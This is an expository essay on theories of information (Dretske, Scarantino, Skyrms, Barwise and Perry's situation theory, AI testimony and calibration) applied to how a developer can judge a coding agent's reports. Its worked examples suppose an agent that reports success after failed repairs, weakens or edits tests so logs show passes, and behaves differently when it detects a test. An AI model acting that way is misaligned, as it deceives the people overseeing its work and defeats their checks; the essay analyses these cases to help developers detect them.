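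### Objections to the strict definition

The definition also excludes much of what people ordinarily call information. In *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes imagines phoning his lawyer, who is on holiday. The office doesn't know where the lawyer is, but it knows he was due to fly to New York yesterday and to be in Washington tomorrow, so he is almost certainly on the East Coast. This is useful information about where he is, although it doesn't make any location certain.

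Scientific instruments raise the same problem. Geiger counters miss some particles and click when there are none. Dretske wrote that an attendant who looks at a boiler's gauge knows the pressure, and Suppes answered that the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads. Even instruments in good working order have small random errors, which is why physicists report a margin of error. It is hard to answer this objection by appealing to channel conditions, because they exclude breakdowns but not the errors of a working device.

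Suppes also rejected the arguments from combinations and chains. The more claims a conclusion depends on, the more doubtful we should be about it, and people who copy or repeat things expect some errors and allow for them. Suppose a second program summarises the agent's reports and turns one in ten admissions of failure into a claim of success. The mutual information between summary and repair is then about 0.12 bits, down from 0.14 for the original reports, so by this measure the chain has lost only some of the information.

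These objections are convincing about how people use the word "information". They are weaker against the example of the bag, which concerns knowledge. Dretske could keep his definition for knowledge and use another word for what the lawyer's office provides.

Anyone who relaxes the definition also has to deal with inverse probabilities. The agent's training and instructions influence how often it reports success after a good fix and after a bad one. The definition uses the inverse, the probability of a good fix given the report, which also depends on how often fixes work in the first place, as in the doping test. With the same reporting habits, the probability of a good fix given a success report is 93% on tasks where 90% of fixes work, but only 28% on tasks where 20% do. It is also harder to say what an inverse probability describes, because an agent can tend to write certain words after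 a failed repair, but words written later can hardly give a repair a tendency to have worked.

The strict definition avoids the numerical part of this problem. If the agent never reports success after a failure, a success report guarantees that the fix is good, no matter how rare good fixes are.

Jäger raises a different problem, about what follows from the information a signal carries. A zebra isn't a painted mule, so if an animal's appearance gives "it is a zebra" a probability of 1, it must also give "it is not a painted mule" a probability of 1. If the second claim was less than certain beforehand, the definition implies that the appearance carries the information that the animal isn't a painted mule. Dretske wanted to deny such results, because a painted mule would look the same. Likewise, a log that carried the information that the tests passed would also carry the information that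 it was not a forged log of failed tests.

One could reply that forgery is an irrelevant alternative, so its probability was 0 from the start and the log adds nothing. Jäger answers that Dretske takes scepticism too seriously to be certain in advance that sceptical possibilities are false. The reply also creates a practical problem, because under Bayes's rule no evidence can raise a probability of 0. A developer who rules out forgery this way has to abandon the whole calculation before any evidence of forgery can count.

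### Scarantino's weaker account

In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), Scarantino drops the requirement of certainty. On his account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data. The information is positive if the probability rises and negative if it falls. A vervet monkey's eagle call carries positive information about eagles because an eagle is more probable given the call than without it.

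Scarantino distinguishes the change in a state's probability from the overall support that the signal and background data give that state, which is the new probability. Dretske's definition required both a rise and a final probability of 1. A signal may double the probability of something and still leave it very improbable. "The bug is fixed" raises the probability of a working fix from 60% to about 70%, so it carries positive information, and the overall support is about 70%.

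On this account, information doesn't have to be true. A monkey may give the eagle call when there is no eagle, and the call will still carry positive information about an eagle. Scarantino defends this against the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a sign of something requires the thing to be there. He imagines a rat that has learned that a bell precedes an electric shock. Once in a thousand trials, the bell precedes sugar pellets instead. On such a trial, Millikan's view would make the bell a sign of sugar, although the rat freezes, as it should given its experience. The probabilities seem more useful than what actually follows the bell for explaining what the rat can learn from it and how the rat behaves.

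The call makes an eagle more probable than it was before, even when no eagle is there. Likewise, a false report from the agent raises the probability that the fix works, and the developer who raises their estimate from 60% to 70% has made no mistake in reasoning.

Scarantino also gives up the guarantee that information produces knowledge, since a belief caused by such information may be false, or true without being knowledge. He accepts that information depends on the background data available to actual or possible recipients, but he doesn't think this makes it subjective. A car's speed is also relative to an observer, yet it is a matter of fact once we specify the observer.

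Scarantino's account also doesn't require the connection between signal and state to be reliable. Suppose that every coin in a man's pocket happens to be silver. For someone who knows about the others, the fact that a certain coin is in his pocket carries the information that it is silver. But the next coin he puts there may be copper. Scarantino treats whether a correlation will last as a separate question from whether a signal carries information now. A developer with a record of an agent's past reports also needs to know whether the correlation will last, so channel conditions still matter.

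### Measuring a single report

Dretske's book also proposed a measure of how much information a single signal carries about a state. The measure is the surprise of the state, log₂(1/p) for a state with prior probability p, minus the uncertainty that remains after the signal. Timpson objects that the result can be large even if the signal and the state are unrelated. Suppose an agent fixes 1% of a set of hard bugs and always reports success. The surprise of a working fix is 6.64 bits, and the uncertainty that remains after the report is 0.08 bits. By this measure, the report carries more than 6.5 bits about success, although the probability of success is still 1% after the report.

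Brian Skyrms, in *The flow of information in signaling games*, defines both the quantity of information in a signal and its content. His measure compares the new probability of a state with the old one:

information in favour of a state = log₂ (new probability / old probability)

If the signal makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the measure is 0. If the signal makes the state less probable, the measure is negative. For Skyrms, the content of the signal is the list of these figures for all the states. The coding agent's two possible messages give the following:

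| Message | State | Before | After | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports success | Fix works | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.23 |
| Reports success | Fix does not work | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| Admits failure | Fix works | 0.60 | 0.16 | −1.93 |
| Admits failure | Fix does not work | 0.40 | 0.84 | +1.07 |

So "fixed" carries about 0.23 bits in favour of success. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) explains that the information in a whole message is the average of its figures for each state, weighted by the states' new probabilities. By this measure, a success report carries only 0.03 bits and an admission of failure carries 0.60 bits. The agent reports success 81% of the time and admits failure 19% of the time, so the average across messages is 0.14 bits, which equals Shannon's mutual information. Most of that average comes from the admissions, even though they are much less common.

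Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how much the probabilities have changed. A developer deciding whether to release the code does need the 70% figure, and it doesn't matter whether it was 60% or 20% before. But someone deciding whether the agent's reports are worth reading at all needs to know the change. Scarantino includes both the probabilities and the changes in a signal's content, along with the states they apply to, because the same numbers could apply to a fix or to something unrelated.

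Godfrey-Smith also suggests measuring how far a signal's content is from the truth as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the actual state given the signal. If the fix works, the success report reduces this distance from 0.74 to 0.51 bits. If the fix doesn't work, the report increases it from 1.32 to 1.75 bits. These changes match the +0.23 and −0.43 in the table. The developer can calculate both changes in advance, but can't tell which applies without finding out whether the fix works.

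It is less clear whether such figures amount to a theory of meaning. Isaac (2018) argues that a list of such logarithms gives a true semantics for signals. Timpson thinks that stating the correlations leaves out why there is any information at all, which is that someone can use them to learn something. He contrasts a book, which contains information because people have written claims in it, with tree rings, from which people can infer how severe past winters were.

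The agent's message resembles both the book and the tree. The list of bits describes the kind of information that tree rings have, and would be the same for a green tick that the agent displayed in the same circumstances. The list also leaves both states possible, whereas the English sentence "the bug is fixed" rules one out. The list is enough for a developer deciding how much to rely on the message, but someone who wants to say that the message is false also needs the meaning of the sentence.

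### The same words for different readers

Because the probabilities depend on background data, one message can carry different amounts of information for different readers. Suppose that five people read "the bug is fixed and all tests pass":

| What the reader knows | Before | After | Bits in favour of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's overall record | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.23 |
| The agent fixes only 20% of bugs of this kind | 0.20 | 0.28 | +0.50 |
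| Hidden instructions require this message after every task | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The fix works, because the reader has checked it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent edited the tests during this repair | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.26 |

The reader who knows that the bug is difficult gets more than twice as many bits from the message as the reader who knows only the overall record, but should still think that the fix probably doesn't work. The bits measure how much the message raises a reader's probability that the fix works, and this reader started with a much lower probability.

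The last row assumes that, after editing tests, the agent reports success 90% of the time when its fix has failed and 60% of the time when it has worked. This could happen if the agent usually didn't notice that it had weakened the tests, but sometimes added a warning when it had made a careful change. A reader who knew these rates would treat the message as evidence that the fix had failed. All five readers understand the sentence, and each draws the right conclusion from what they know.

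### True information from a false sentence

Even on Dretske's strict definition, a false sentence can carry information, as long as that information is something other than what the sentence says. An agent whose messages are always wrong would write "the bug is fixed" after every failure and "the bug is still there" after every success. Its false message "the bug is fixed" would therefore carry the information that the bug is still there. The mutual information would be the full 0.97 bits, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary agent, but a reader would have to know about the reversal to benefit from it.

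A false report from the ordinary agent can also be informative. Suppose the developer runs the program, sees the bug again, and concludes that the report of success was false. Suppose also that the agent ran the tests in half of its failed repairs, and that it reported success in 30% of the failed repairs it tested and 90% of those it didn't, or 60% overall. The false report then raises the probability that the agent skipped the tests from 50% to 75%, so it carries about 0.58 bits in favour of that conclusion. The same report carried only 0.23 bits about the fix while the developer still thought it might be true.

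## What an output shows about the situation that produced it

The developer could infer skipped tests from a false report only because the example supplied the rates at which the agent skips tests and reports success. Probabilities determine how far a report should change the developer's mind, but someone first has to work out how reports, tests and instructions are connected. The logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry introduced situation theory in the early 1980s as an account of such connections. *Situations and Attitudes* (Barwise and Perry, 1983) takes much of its idea of information from Dretske, but focuses on what one part of the world can show about another rather than on measuring information.

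### Situations, infons and types

A situation is a part of the world in which particular things have properties and relations at particular places and times. The agent's ten minutes of work on the code are one situation, and the developer's reading of the report is another.

An infon is an item of information that a situation may or may not support. It consists of a relation, the things that might stand in that relation, and a 1 or a 0 for whether they do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information*, Mary buys cheese at the local market. That situation supports the infon

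⟨⟨bought, who: Mary, what: cheese, 1⟩⟩

and does not support the same infon with a 0. It also doesn't support the infon that Armstrong landed on the moon, because Armstrong is no part of what happened at the market.

A situation can leave a question open. Ersan and Akman (1994) point out in *Situated Modeling of Epistemic Puzzles* that a situation that doesn't support the infon that Bob is running need not support the infon that he isn't. Similarly, a log with no line about test 12 supports neither the infon that the test passed nor the infon that it failed. The developer can conclude that the agent never ran the test only if they also know, for example, that the software records every command.

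No situation happens twice, but according to Barwise and Perry, people can learn from one situation what to expect in another because situations share features and so fall into types. A type might contain all the situations in which someone buys cheese, or all those in which an agent reports success. A type of sign has a constant meaning, though each particular sign of that type indicates something different. A fresh bear footprint always means that a bear has passed recently. The print on this path means that a bear was here a short while ago, and the print someone found last week meant that a bear had been where that print was found.

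### Constraints

A constraint is a regularity by which one type of situation involves another. In symbols, S ⇒ S′ means that for every situation of type S there is a connected situation of type S′. Smoke involves fire, so someone who sees smoke and is familiar with the constraint can infer a fire they can't see. Barwise and Perry call this familiarity attunement, and it need not be conscious. They sort constraints by what maintains them:

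- **Necessary constraints** follow from how we classify things. Kissing involves touching, so anyone who learns that Mary kissed Bill can conclude that she touched him. In the same way, a log on which all 43 tests passed indicates that test 12 did not fail.
- **Nomic constraints** are patterns in nature, such as the one between smoke and fire. Some hold only locally. A good basketball player knows without calculation how a thrown ball will fall, but that knowledge would let her down on the moon.
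- **Conventional constraints** depend on a community's practice. A school bell means that class is over, unless the bell is faulty or the principal has decided that class should go on.

Any of these can also be conditional, meaning it depends on background facts like Dretske's channel conditions. Barwise and Perry's example is a bird that treats seeing something as a sign that it can fly straight there. This worked well where birds evolved because there was no glass. The bird never had to know that it was relying on this, and in most places it still gets accurate information. When it flies into a window, it has misinformation, even though it interpreted what it saw as it always did.

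The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a constraint isn't enough by itself, because the two particular situations must also be connected. On a working radar, a dot moving up the screen indicates that the plane the radar is tracking is flying north, but it indicates nothing about other planes. If the radar breaks, the dot may move up while the plane flies south. A controller can therefore be wrong about whether the radar is working, or about which plane the dot represents, without anything on the screen looking unusual.

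A sign may also indicate something unspecific. Smoke pouring out of a lumber yard indicates that something inside is burning, but not whether it is the tractor or the paint thinner. Similarly, a failed test indicates that the code and the test disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

### Reasoning back to the speaker

Barwise and Perry apply the same idea to language. On their account, the meaning of a simple declarative sentence is a relation between two situations, the one in which someone utters it and the one it describes. For "I am sitting", the relation is roughly this:

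An utterance situation u is related to a described situation e if and only if some person a is speaking at some place and time l in u and is sitting at l in e.

If Fred utters the sentence at noon, it describes a situation in which Fred is sitting at noon. A hearer who knows the sentence's meaning and the circumstances of the utterance can work out what it describes.

Because the meaning is a relation, the hearer can also use it in the opposite direction. Barwise and Perry imagine a man at a costume party, so well disguised that only the host knows who he is. His wife arrives and he says, "That's my wife." Two guests learn different things from this one sentence about the same marriage. A stranger learns that the woman is his wife. A family friend who recognises her, but hasn't yet seen through his disguise, already knows whose wife she is and so learns who the man is.

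Barwise and Perry give a simpler example from their own book, the sentence "Reagan is president." It describes Reagan and doesn't mention the writing of the book, but anyone who knows when he was in office can tell roughly when they wrote it. They use the term "fallacy of misplaced information" for the assumption that everything an utterance conveys must belong to what it describes.

For the coding agent, suppose that three agents are working on three copies of the code, and the developer knows that the tests pass only on the second copy. An unsigned message arrives: "All tests pass on this copy." If it is true, the second agent wrote it. The guest at the party makes a similar assumption, since the man in the costume could be joking. The assumption is a good deal riskier with agents. If each agent is equally likely to have sent the message, and each would write it 95% of the time when the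 tests pass and 60% of the time when they don't, the probability that it came from the second agent is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.60) = 0.44

The developer started at one in three, so the message has helped only a little. The reliability of reasoning backward from an output in this way depends on how truthful the source is.

Barwise and Perry's first example partly avoids the problem. If you tell me that it is raining and you are wrong, I can't learn about the weather from you, but I can still learn that you believe it is raining. They add that I would not treat your words as a sign of rain unless I was convinced that you believed them. It is much less clear whether a developer can infer in the same way what an agent believes. The false report may indicate only that this agent tends to write such sentences in situations of this type.

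### The X-ray and reflexive content

In one of the book's examples, Barwise's dog Jackie is limping. A vet takes an X-ray, sees the break, and tells her owner Jonny, "She has a broken leg". Both learn that Jackie's leg is broken, but the vet relies on a constraint between patterns on film and broken bones, while Jonny, who can't read X-rays, relies on the conventions of English.

Perry later returned to the case with the philosopher David Israel. In *What is Information?* (1990), they distinguish what the X-ray shows by itself from what it shows once we add a further fact. By itself, given how X-rays work, it shows that the animal X-rayed has a broken leg, without identifying the animal as Jackie. If we add that the vet took this X-ray of Jackie, it shows that Jackie has a broken leg.

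*Information and Architecture* (Israel and Perry, 1991) calls information of the first sort reflexive, because it is about the sign itself and whatever produced it. It depends on constraints but not on connecting facts, such as which dog was on the table. Information that does depend on connecting facts is called incremental. In the paper's example, the staff of a physician's office always shake thermometers down after use and store them somewhere cool, so a high reading on a thermometer lying on the desk would indicate that its last user had a fever. To conclude that a particular patient has a fever, the physician also needs to know who used it.

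This distinction shows where a common kind of mistake occurs. If a veterinary assistant swaps two X-rays, the one in Jackie's file still correctly shows that the animal it was taken of has a broken leg. The vet's only mistake is concluding that the animal is Jackie.

Perry extended the idea to utterances. The reflexive content of an utterance is what must be true of the utterance itself, and of how it came about, for the utterance to be true. Someone who finds an unsigned, undated note that reads "I have run the tests" doesn't know who wrote it or which tests it means, but does know that it is true only if the writer had run the relevant tests before writing it.

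Applied to "all tests pass", this gives the developer a way to separate the steps:

1. The message is true only if the tests it concerns passed on the version of the code it concerns.
2. This message came from the repair session the developer started an hour ago.
3. That session worked on the main copy of the code, with the full set of 43 tests.
4. Nobody has changed the code since.
5. So if the message is true, all 43 tests pass on the main copy now.

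The first step is the reflexive content, and the next three are connecting facts that the message doesn't mention. If the agent worked on a copy from which someone had already removed a failing test, its message would be true of that copy, but the developer would be wrong about the main copy. Checking whether agents tell the truth would not catch this error, because the third step is the false one.

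### Channels and inference rules

In 1997, Barwise and the philosopher Jerry Seligman published a theory that made the idea of a connection more exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies to any system with interrelated parts. Each part has a classification, which is a set of instances and the types they fall under. The radar example has one classification of screens, one of planes, and one of whole monitoring situations. A screen and a plane are connected if they belong to the same monitoring situation. The screen's type then indicates the plane's type if a suitable regularity holds across all monitoring situations. These situations form the core of what Barwise and Seligman call a channel.

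For a coding agent, the parts could be reports and copies of the code, and the core would be the set of repair sessions. This helps mainly by making the developer specify which sessions the regularity is supposed to cover. The encyclopedia gives the example of a controller who has only used ACME monitors. Some of the regularities this controller relies on may not hold for other brands, and the controller may have missed regularities that hold for all brands. A developer who has worked with only one company's models is in a similar position when switching to another's.

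Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym (2026), in *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, start from inference instead of truth. They replace the infon with the "inferon", a basic item of information whose meaning comes from rules of inference. One such rule lets us infer "Amber is a fox" from "Amber is a vixen". A piece of information includes some rules of its own, and it reaches a receiver only if the receiver can derive the statement from those rules and the ones they already had. On this account, a constraint captures a possible rule of inference, and a receiver is attuned to the constraint if they accept the rule.

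This proposal fits logs well. Many test programs finish by returning a number, with 0 for success. Only someone who has that rule can derive "the tests passed" from the 0. The proposal helps state who can learn what from an output, but it helps less in deciding which rules should be accepted. Collinson and colleagues describe their work as a first step, with the question of whether information must be correct still largely unresolved.

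### What the agent's report and log indicate

The developer can now go through an output feature by feature and ask what constraint supports each inference and when that constraint would fail. The features below are invented but ordinary.

| Feature | What it indicates | Constraint behind the inference | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report mentions "the bug", not "a bug" | Task: someone had already pointed out a particular bug | English speakers use "the" for things the reader can identify | The model uses "the" as people do |
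| The log begins with the agent opening the payment files | Task: the request concerned payments | Agents usually start with files related to the request | The agent doesn't open these files first on every task |
| Every report ends with a ticket number | Instructions: someone asked for the number | Models usually follow instructions about format | The model doesn't add such numbers unasked |
| The log contains the test program's results | Tools: the agent could run programs, and ran this one | The test program prints results in this form when it runs | The agent didn't write these lines itself |
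| The log contains no test command | Tools: the agent did not run the tests | The software records every command | The log is complete |
| The report calls version 4 of a library the latest, although version 5 is out | Model: most of its training text is older than version 5 | Models tend to repeat what their training text treats as current | The agent had no newer source to consult |

The last row repeats the Reagan example, in which a sentence about a library lets a reader estimate when the model's developers collected its training text.

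These inferences vary a lot in strength. The inference from the test program's results rests on how someone built the program, which a developer can check by reading the code. The inference from the ticket numbers rests on a tendency of language models, but a model trained on many reports with ticket numbers might add them without instructions. One way to decide between these explanations is to check whether the numbers are real, since a model without access to the ticket system could invent a plausible number but would rarely match the right ticket. People can sometimes recover hidden instructions from a model's outputs.

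Inferences can also be joined together. If the log indicates that the tests passed, and passing tests indicate that the new feature works, then the log indicates that the feature works, provided that neither constraint has conditions. This is Dretske's xerox principle. Barwise and Perry noticed that conditions complicate it. They imagine one constraint that holds up to midnight on 31 December 1999 and another that holds only afterwards. Each could be useful in its own period, but nobody could use the two together because no situation meets both conditions.

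Something similar can happen with an agent. Suppose a log is good evidence about the intended tests only if the agent couldn't edit them. Suppose also that passing tests are good evidence about a new feature only if the agent has added tests for it, which requires permission to edit the tests. Each inference is reasonable in its own setting, but no repair meets both conditions. A developer who has seen each inference succeed separately may not notice the conflict.

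### What the wording shows about the model

Some features of an output can help identify the model that produced it, even when they are unrelated to the subject. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) to identify which of several models had written a passage. The classifiers succeeded, so the models' outputs must differ in some regular way, even when they answer the same kinds of questions.

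In the terms of situation theory, such a classifier is attuned to a constraint between types of wording and types of source. The constraint is conditional, and one easily overlooked condition is that the passage was written by one of the models the classifier chooses among. A classifier trained to choose among five models will assign a passage to one of them even if a sixth model or a person wrote it. Its answer then gives only the reflexive information that the passage resembles this model's texts more than those of the other four. To conclude that this model wrote the coding agent's report, the developer also needs a reason to believe the connecting fact, which is that one of the five wrote it.

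In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model with some trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, generate strings of numbers. They then trained a second model on the strings. The second model acquired the trait, although numbers have no apparent connection with animals. The effect depended on both models being developed from the same underlying model.

This is hard to describe in terms of literal content or implicature, since a string of numbers has no stated or implied meaning about animals. It is easier to describe in situation theory. The strings come from a situation in which a model had the trait, and the trait evidently has some regular connection to the numbers the model generated. The models' shared origin is a background condition for that connection to have this effect. One plausible explanation is that the two models' internal settings are so similar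 that training the second to imitate the first on any material, even numbers, also makes it more like the first in other respects.

Barwise and Perry's theory fits this case only partly, because it describes organisms that pick up information and act on it. Training on the numbers gives the second model the first model's preference, without the second model inferring that the first had it. A person who inspects a text for its subject matter may therefore miss some of what training on it would pass on.

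### What makes a constraint real

All of these inferences assume that the constraint exists, and situation theory gives little guidance on how to tell whether it does. Suppose an agent has begun 20 of its reports with "Done", and all 20 were true. This could be a constraint or luck. If one in ten such reports were false in the long run, 20 in a row would still be true about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

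More data would reduce the role of luck, but Barwise and Perry hold that even a pattern with no exceptions could be accidental, and that accidental patterns do not give rise to meaning. In their formal theory, "involves" is a basic relation that they do not define in terms of what happens. The alternative, which they associate with David Hume, is that a constraint is nothing more than the pattern. They think building the theory on that view would be a mistake because it would fill the world with too much meaning, but they say they are not sure the view is wrong.

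A reader who accepts their view still needs a way to recognise a real constraint, since nobody can observe the basic relation. The most useful substitute is probably to ask what produces the pattern and whether it would continue if something else changed. If "Done" appears because a separate program adds it after rerunning the tests, the developer has reason to expect the next such report to be true. If the agent just happens to have used the word on easy tasks, the pattern should disappear when the tasks get harder. The developer may have to experiment to find the cause.

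It can also be hard to tell whether the background conditions still hold. A developer can succeed for a long time without thinking about them, but that success doesn't show that they do. The log can't show it either, so the developer has to check something else, such as a version history that records every change to the tests. That history is reliable only if the agent couldn't rewrite it. Eventually the developer has to rely on a condition that they control or are willing to trust. This is harder if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test, because a condition might hold only while someone is checking it.

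Later versions of situation theory allow constraints to be probabilistic, so a developer can at least include doubt about a condition in the calculation. Suppose that the intended tests would pass after 60% of repairs, and that the log always shows a pass in those cases. Suppose also that the agent weakens the tests in 10% of repairs, regardless of whether the repair worked, and that the log always shows a pass when it does. A log that shows a pass then makes it about 94% probable that the intended tests would pass (60 cases in 64).

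A radar breaks regardless of where the planes are going, but an agent under pressure to finish may weaken tests more often when its repair has failed. Those are the cases where the developer most needs a sound test. If the same 10% of weakened tests all fall among the failed repairs, the log shows a false pass in 10 cases out of 100 instead of 4, and the probability that a pass reflects a working repair drops to about 86% (60 cases in 70).

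## How reliable an output is, and how a reader can tell

To judge a real agent's report, the developer has to estimate rates like these or find some other reason to believe it. Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason that should be. An output can seem like a colleague's statement, which we accept partly because the colleague is accountable for it, or like a thermometer reading, which we accept because someone has tested the thermometer.

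### Testimony, instruments and a possible third category

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three assumptions in the usual philosophical accounts of testimony. A testifier must intend to tell us something, be a rational and responsible agent whom we can assess as such, and be the kind of thing we can trust. Trust here means more than the reliance we place on a bridge, because someone we trust can betray us. If a computer gives a false answer, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program, not the computer. Freiman agrees that conversational AI systems lack all three features.

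The main objection to treating "all tests pass" as testimony is therefore that no speaker takes responsibility for it. The people whose writing trained the model may have reported carefully, but *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that the model inherits only traces of their practice. Their care supports the output only if the corrections that kept them accurate survived selection and training. The paper predicts that training will preserve typical wording better than facts about who made a claim and what counted against it. If so, a coding agent may reproduce the form of a careful engineer's report more reliably than the checking behind it.

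Many people treat AI outputs as testimony. Petruzella (2026) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique* that users argue with chatbots, expect consistency from them and take "You're right, I was mistaken" as a real correction. By contrast, we check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. Petruzella objects that people stop treating outputs as testimony only when a system describes its own inner states. But the fact that people treat other outputs as testimony doesn't show that they are right to. For example, a retraction is no evidence of an error if the system backs down whenever a user objects.

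The instrument view avoids the question of who is responsible for the claim. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) starts from the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has a good reason to assume so. The user may have seen it give good results repeatedly, or heard from others that it does. Iizuka thinks stability is what matters. Someone who knows that a clock is always ten minutes fast can still tell the time from it, but no one can tell the time from a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

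One difficulty for this view is that thermometers don't produce sentences, and theories of instruments explain little about how we get a claim from a sentence. The range of questions a language model is asked seems to be a bigger difficulty. A thermometer measures only temperature, so a few comparisons with a better thermometer cover most of its uses. A language model answers questions about tax law, payment software and birthdays, and its record in one field may be a poor guide to its reliability in another.

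Freiman proposes a third category, "AI-testimony". On his definition, a person gains knowledge of a claim in this way if four conditions hold:

- The output states the claim, or the person can infer the claim from it.
- An AI system generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
- Receiving it feels much like being told the same thing by a person.
- The claim is true.

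Responsibility then falls on the people and institutions behind the system, though Freiman leaves open how to divide it among them.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that readers can't use such a definition to decide when to rely on an output. The definition may also exclude cases that matter. Bell imagines a student who has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. Her professor can see that a machine wrote it and still learns something about Soviet media. But the essay may not count as AI-testimony, because the student selected it. The condition about how the output feels also has little to do with truth, because people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment trusted longer explanations more, even though they were no more accurate.

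Iizuka proposes that a reader who takes an output at face value regards the system as a testifier, while one who uses it as evidence for some other claim regards it as an instrument. Suppose a man sees all colours reversed and calls the clear sky yellow. A researcher who has studied him can learn from his words that the sky is blue. Similarly, ChatGPT often translated "defeat", a technical term in the theory of knowledge, as the Japanese word for losing, and a philosopher who knew this could correct it each time. Such habits are easier to discover in an AI system than in a person, because users can repeat a question many times and share what they find. But these inferences are reliable only while the habits last. If someone corrected the man's vision, the researcher would start drawing false conclusions from true statements, and a new version of a model can have the same effect.

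For outputs that readers take at face value, Iizuka gives a simple model of filtering. Suppose 60% of a system's statements are true, and the reader correctly judges 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones. Then 93% of the statements the reader accepts will be true. Under the odds rule, the reader's judgement is a second piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 13.5. The improvement comes entirely from the reader's ability to recognise mistakes, so if the reader did no better than a coin toss, only 60% of the accepted statements would be true. Iizuka accepts that nobody knows how good this ability is, since false statements by AI systems may not show the signs that people's do.

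Bell prefers to reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, wherever the comparison holds, and to use what philosophers already know about testimony. The conditions for the comparison come from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogies. The system and the human must share observable features, those features must produce the property we care about in humans, and no known difference may stop them from producing it in the system. For example, someone choosing between two human experts can consider their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, and Bell thinks someone choosing between two AI systems can do the same.

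Bell accepts that this method doesn't directly answer harder questions, such as which kinds of training make a model's outputs worth believing. The method might also encourage people to attribute minds to machines, although Bell replies that using an analogy properly includes noticing where it fails. The analogy may well fail for agreement among experts, which counts for less if they all learned from mostly the same text.

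Under all of these proposals, the reader still needs to know how often such outputs are right, unless we are entitled to believe an output without any evidence. That is hard to defend if nobody is accountable for it.

### Track records and calibration

The simplest evidence of an output's reliability is a record of similar outputs that someone has checked. If 35 of an agent's 50 checked success reports were true, the best estimate is that 70% of its success reports are true, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 83%. With 700 true reports out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 67% to 73%. The developer should also check some admissions of failure, since success reports alone can't show how much more often tasks succeed when the agent reports success than when it admits failure.

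Some systems give a probability with each answer. Such a system is calibrated if the probabilities match how often its answers are true, so that answers given an 80% probability are true 80% of the time. The developer can test this by grouping past answers by their stated probability and counting how many in each group were true.

A calibrated agent can still be uninformative. An agent whose fixes work 60% of the time could state "60%" after every repair and be perfectly calibrated, but the developer would learn nothing about which repairs worked. Another calibrated agent with the same success rate might state "90%" after half of its repairs and "30%" after the other half. It is six times as likely to state "90%" after a fix that works as after one that fails (a likelihood ratio of 6). A badly calibrated agent can also be useful if it is miscalibrated in a consistent way. If its "99%" has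 long gone with an 80% success rate, the developer can interpret it as 80%.

A stated probability looks like a system's report about itself, and Petruzella argues that training makes such reports suspect. If developers train a system to express uncertainty about its inner states, the uncertainty it expresses may just be a result of that training. A developer can still check calibration by counting how often the system's fixes work when it says it is "90% sure", whether or not that phrase describes anything inside the model.

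### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual ways of training and testing models reward confident guesses. They developed the argument in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Some false statements arise in the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, and for every correct date there are 364 incorrect ones that look equally plausible. The article proves, for a simplified setting, that the rate of false statements after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals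 of countries, which appear many times.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. But most of the popular tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 50 questions out of 100 and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers only the questions it knows, it scores 50, and all its answers are right. If it also guesses the rest, it scores 55 on average, but only 55% of its answers are right. Guessing raises the score, but it gives a reader much less reason to trust a confident answer.

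Similarly, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

One remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, then answering gains, on average,

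p − L(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, and explained the scoring in each question. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, the score for declining every question. This implies that fewer than 75% of their answers were right when the rules made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and fewer than 90% when the threshold was 90%. So when a user asks a model to answer only if it is 90% sure, fewer than 90% of its answers may be right.

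### Asking the same model again

When a model is guessing, it will often give a different answer if someone asks again. Farquhar and colleagues used this idea in *Nature* in 2024 to detect invented answers. They sampled several answers to one question and grouped those with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. Their measure, semantic entropy, is the Shannon entropy of how the answers are distributed across the groups.

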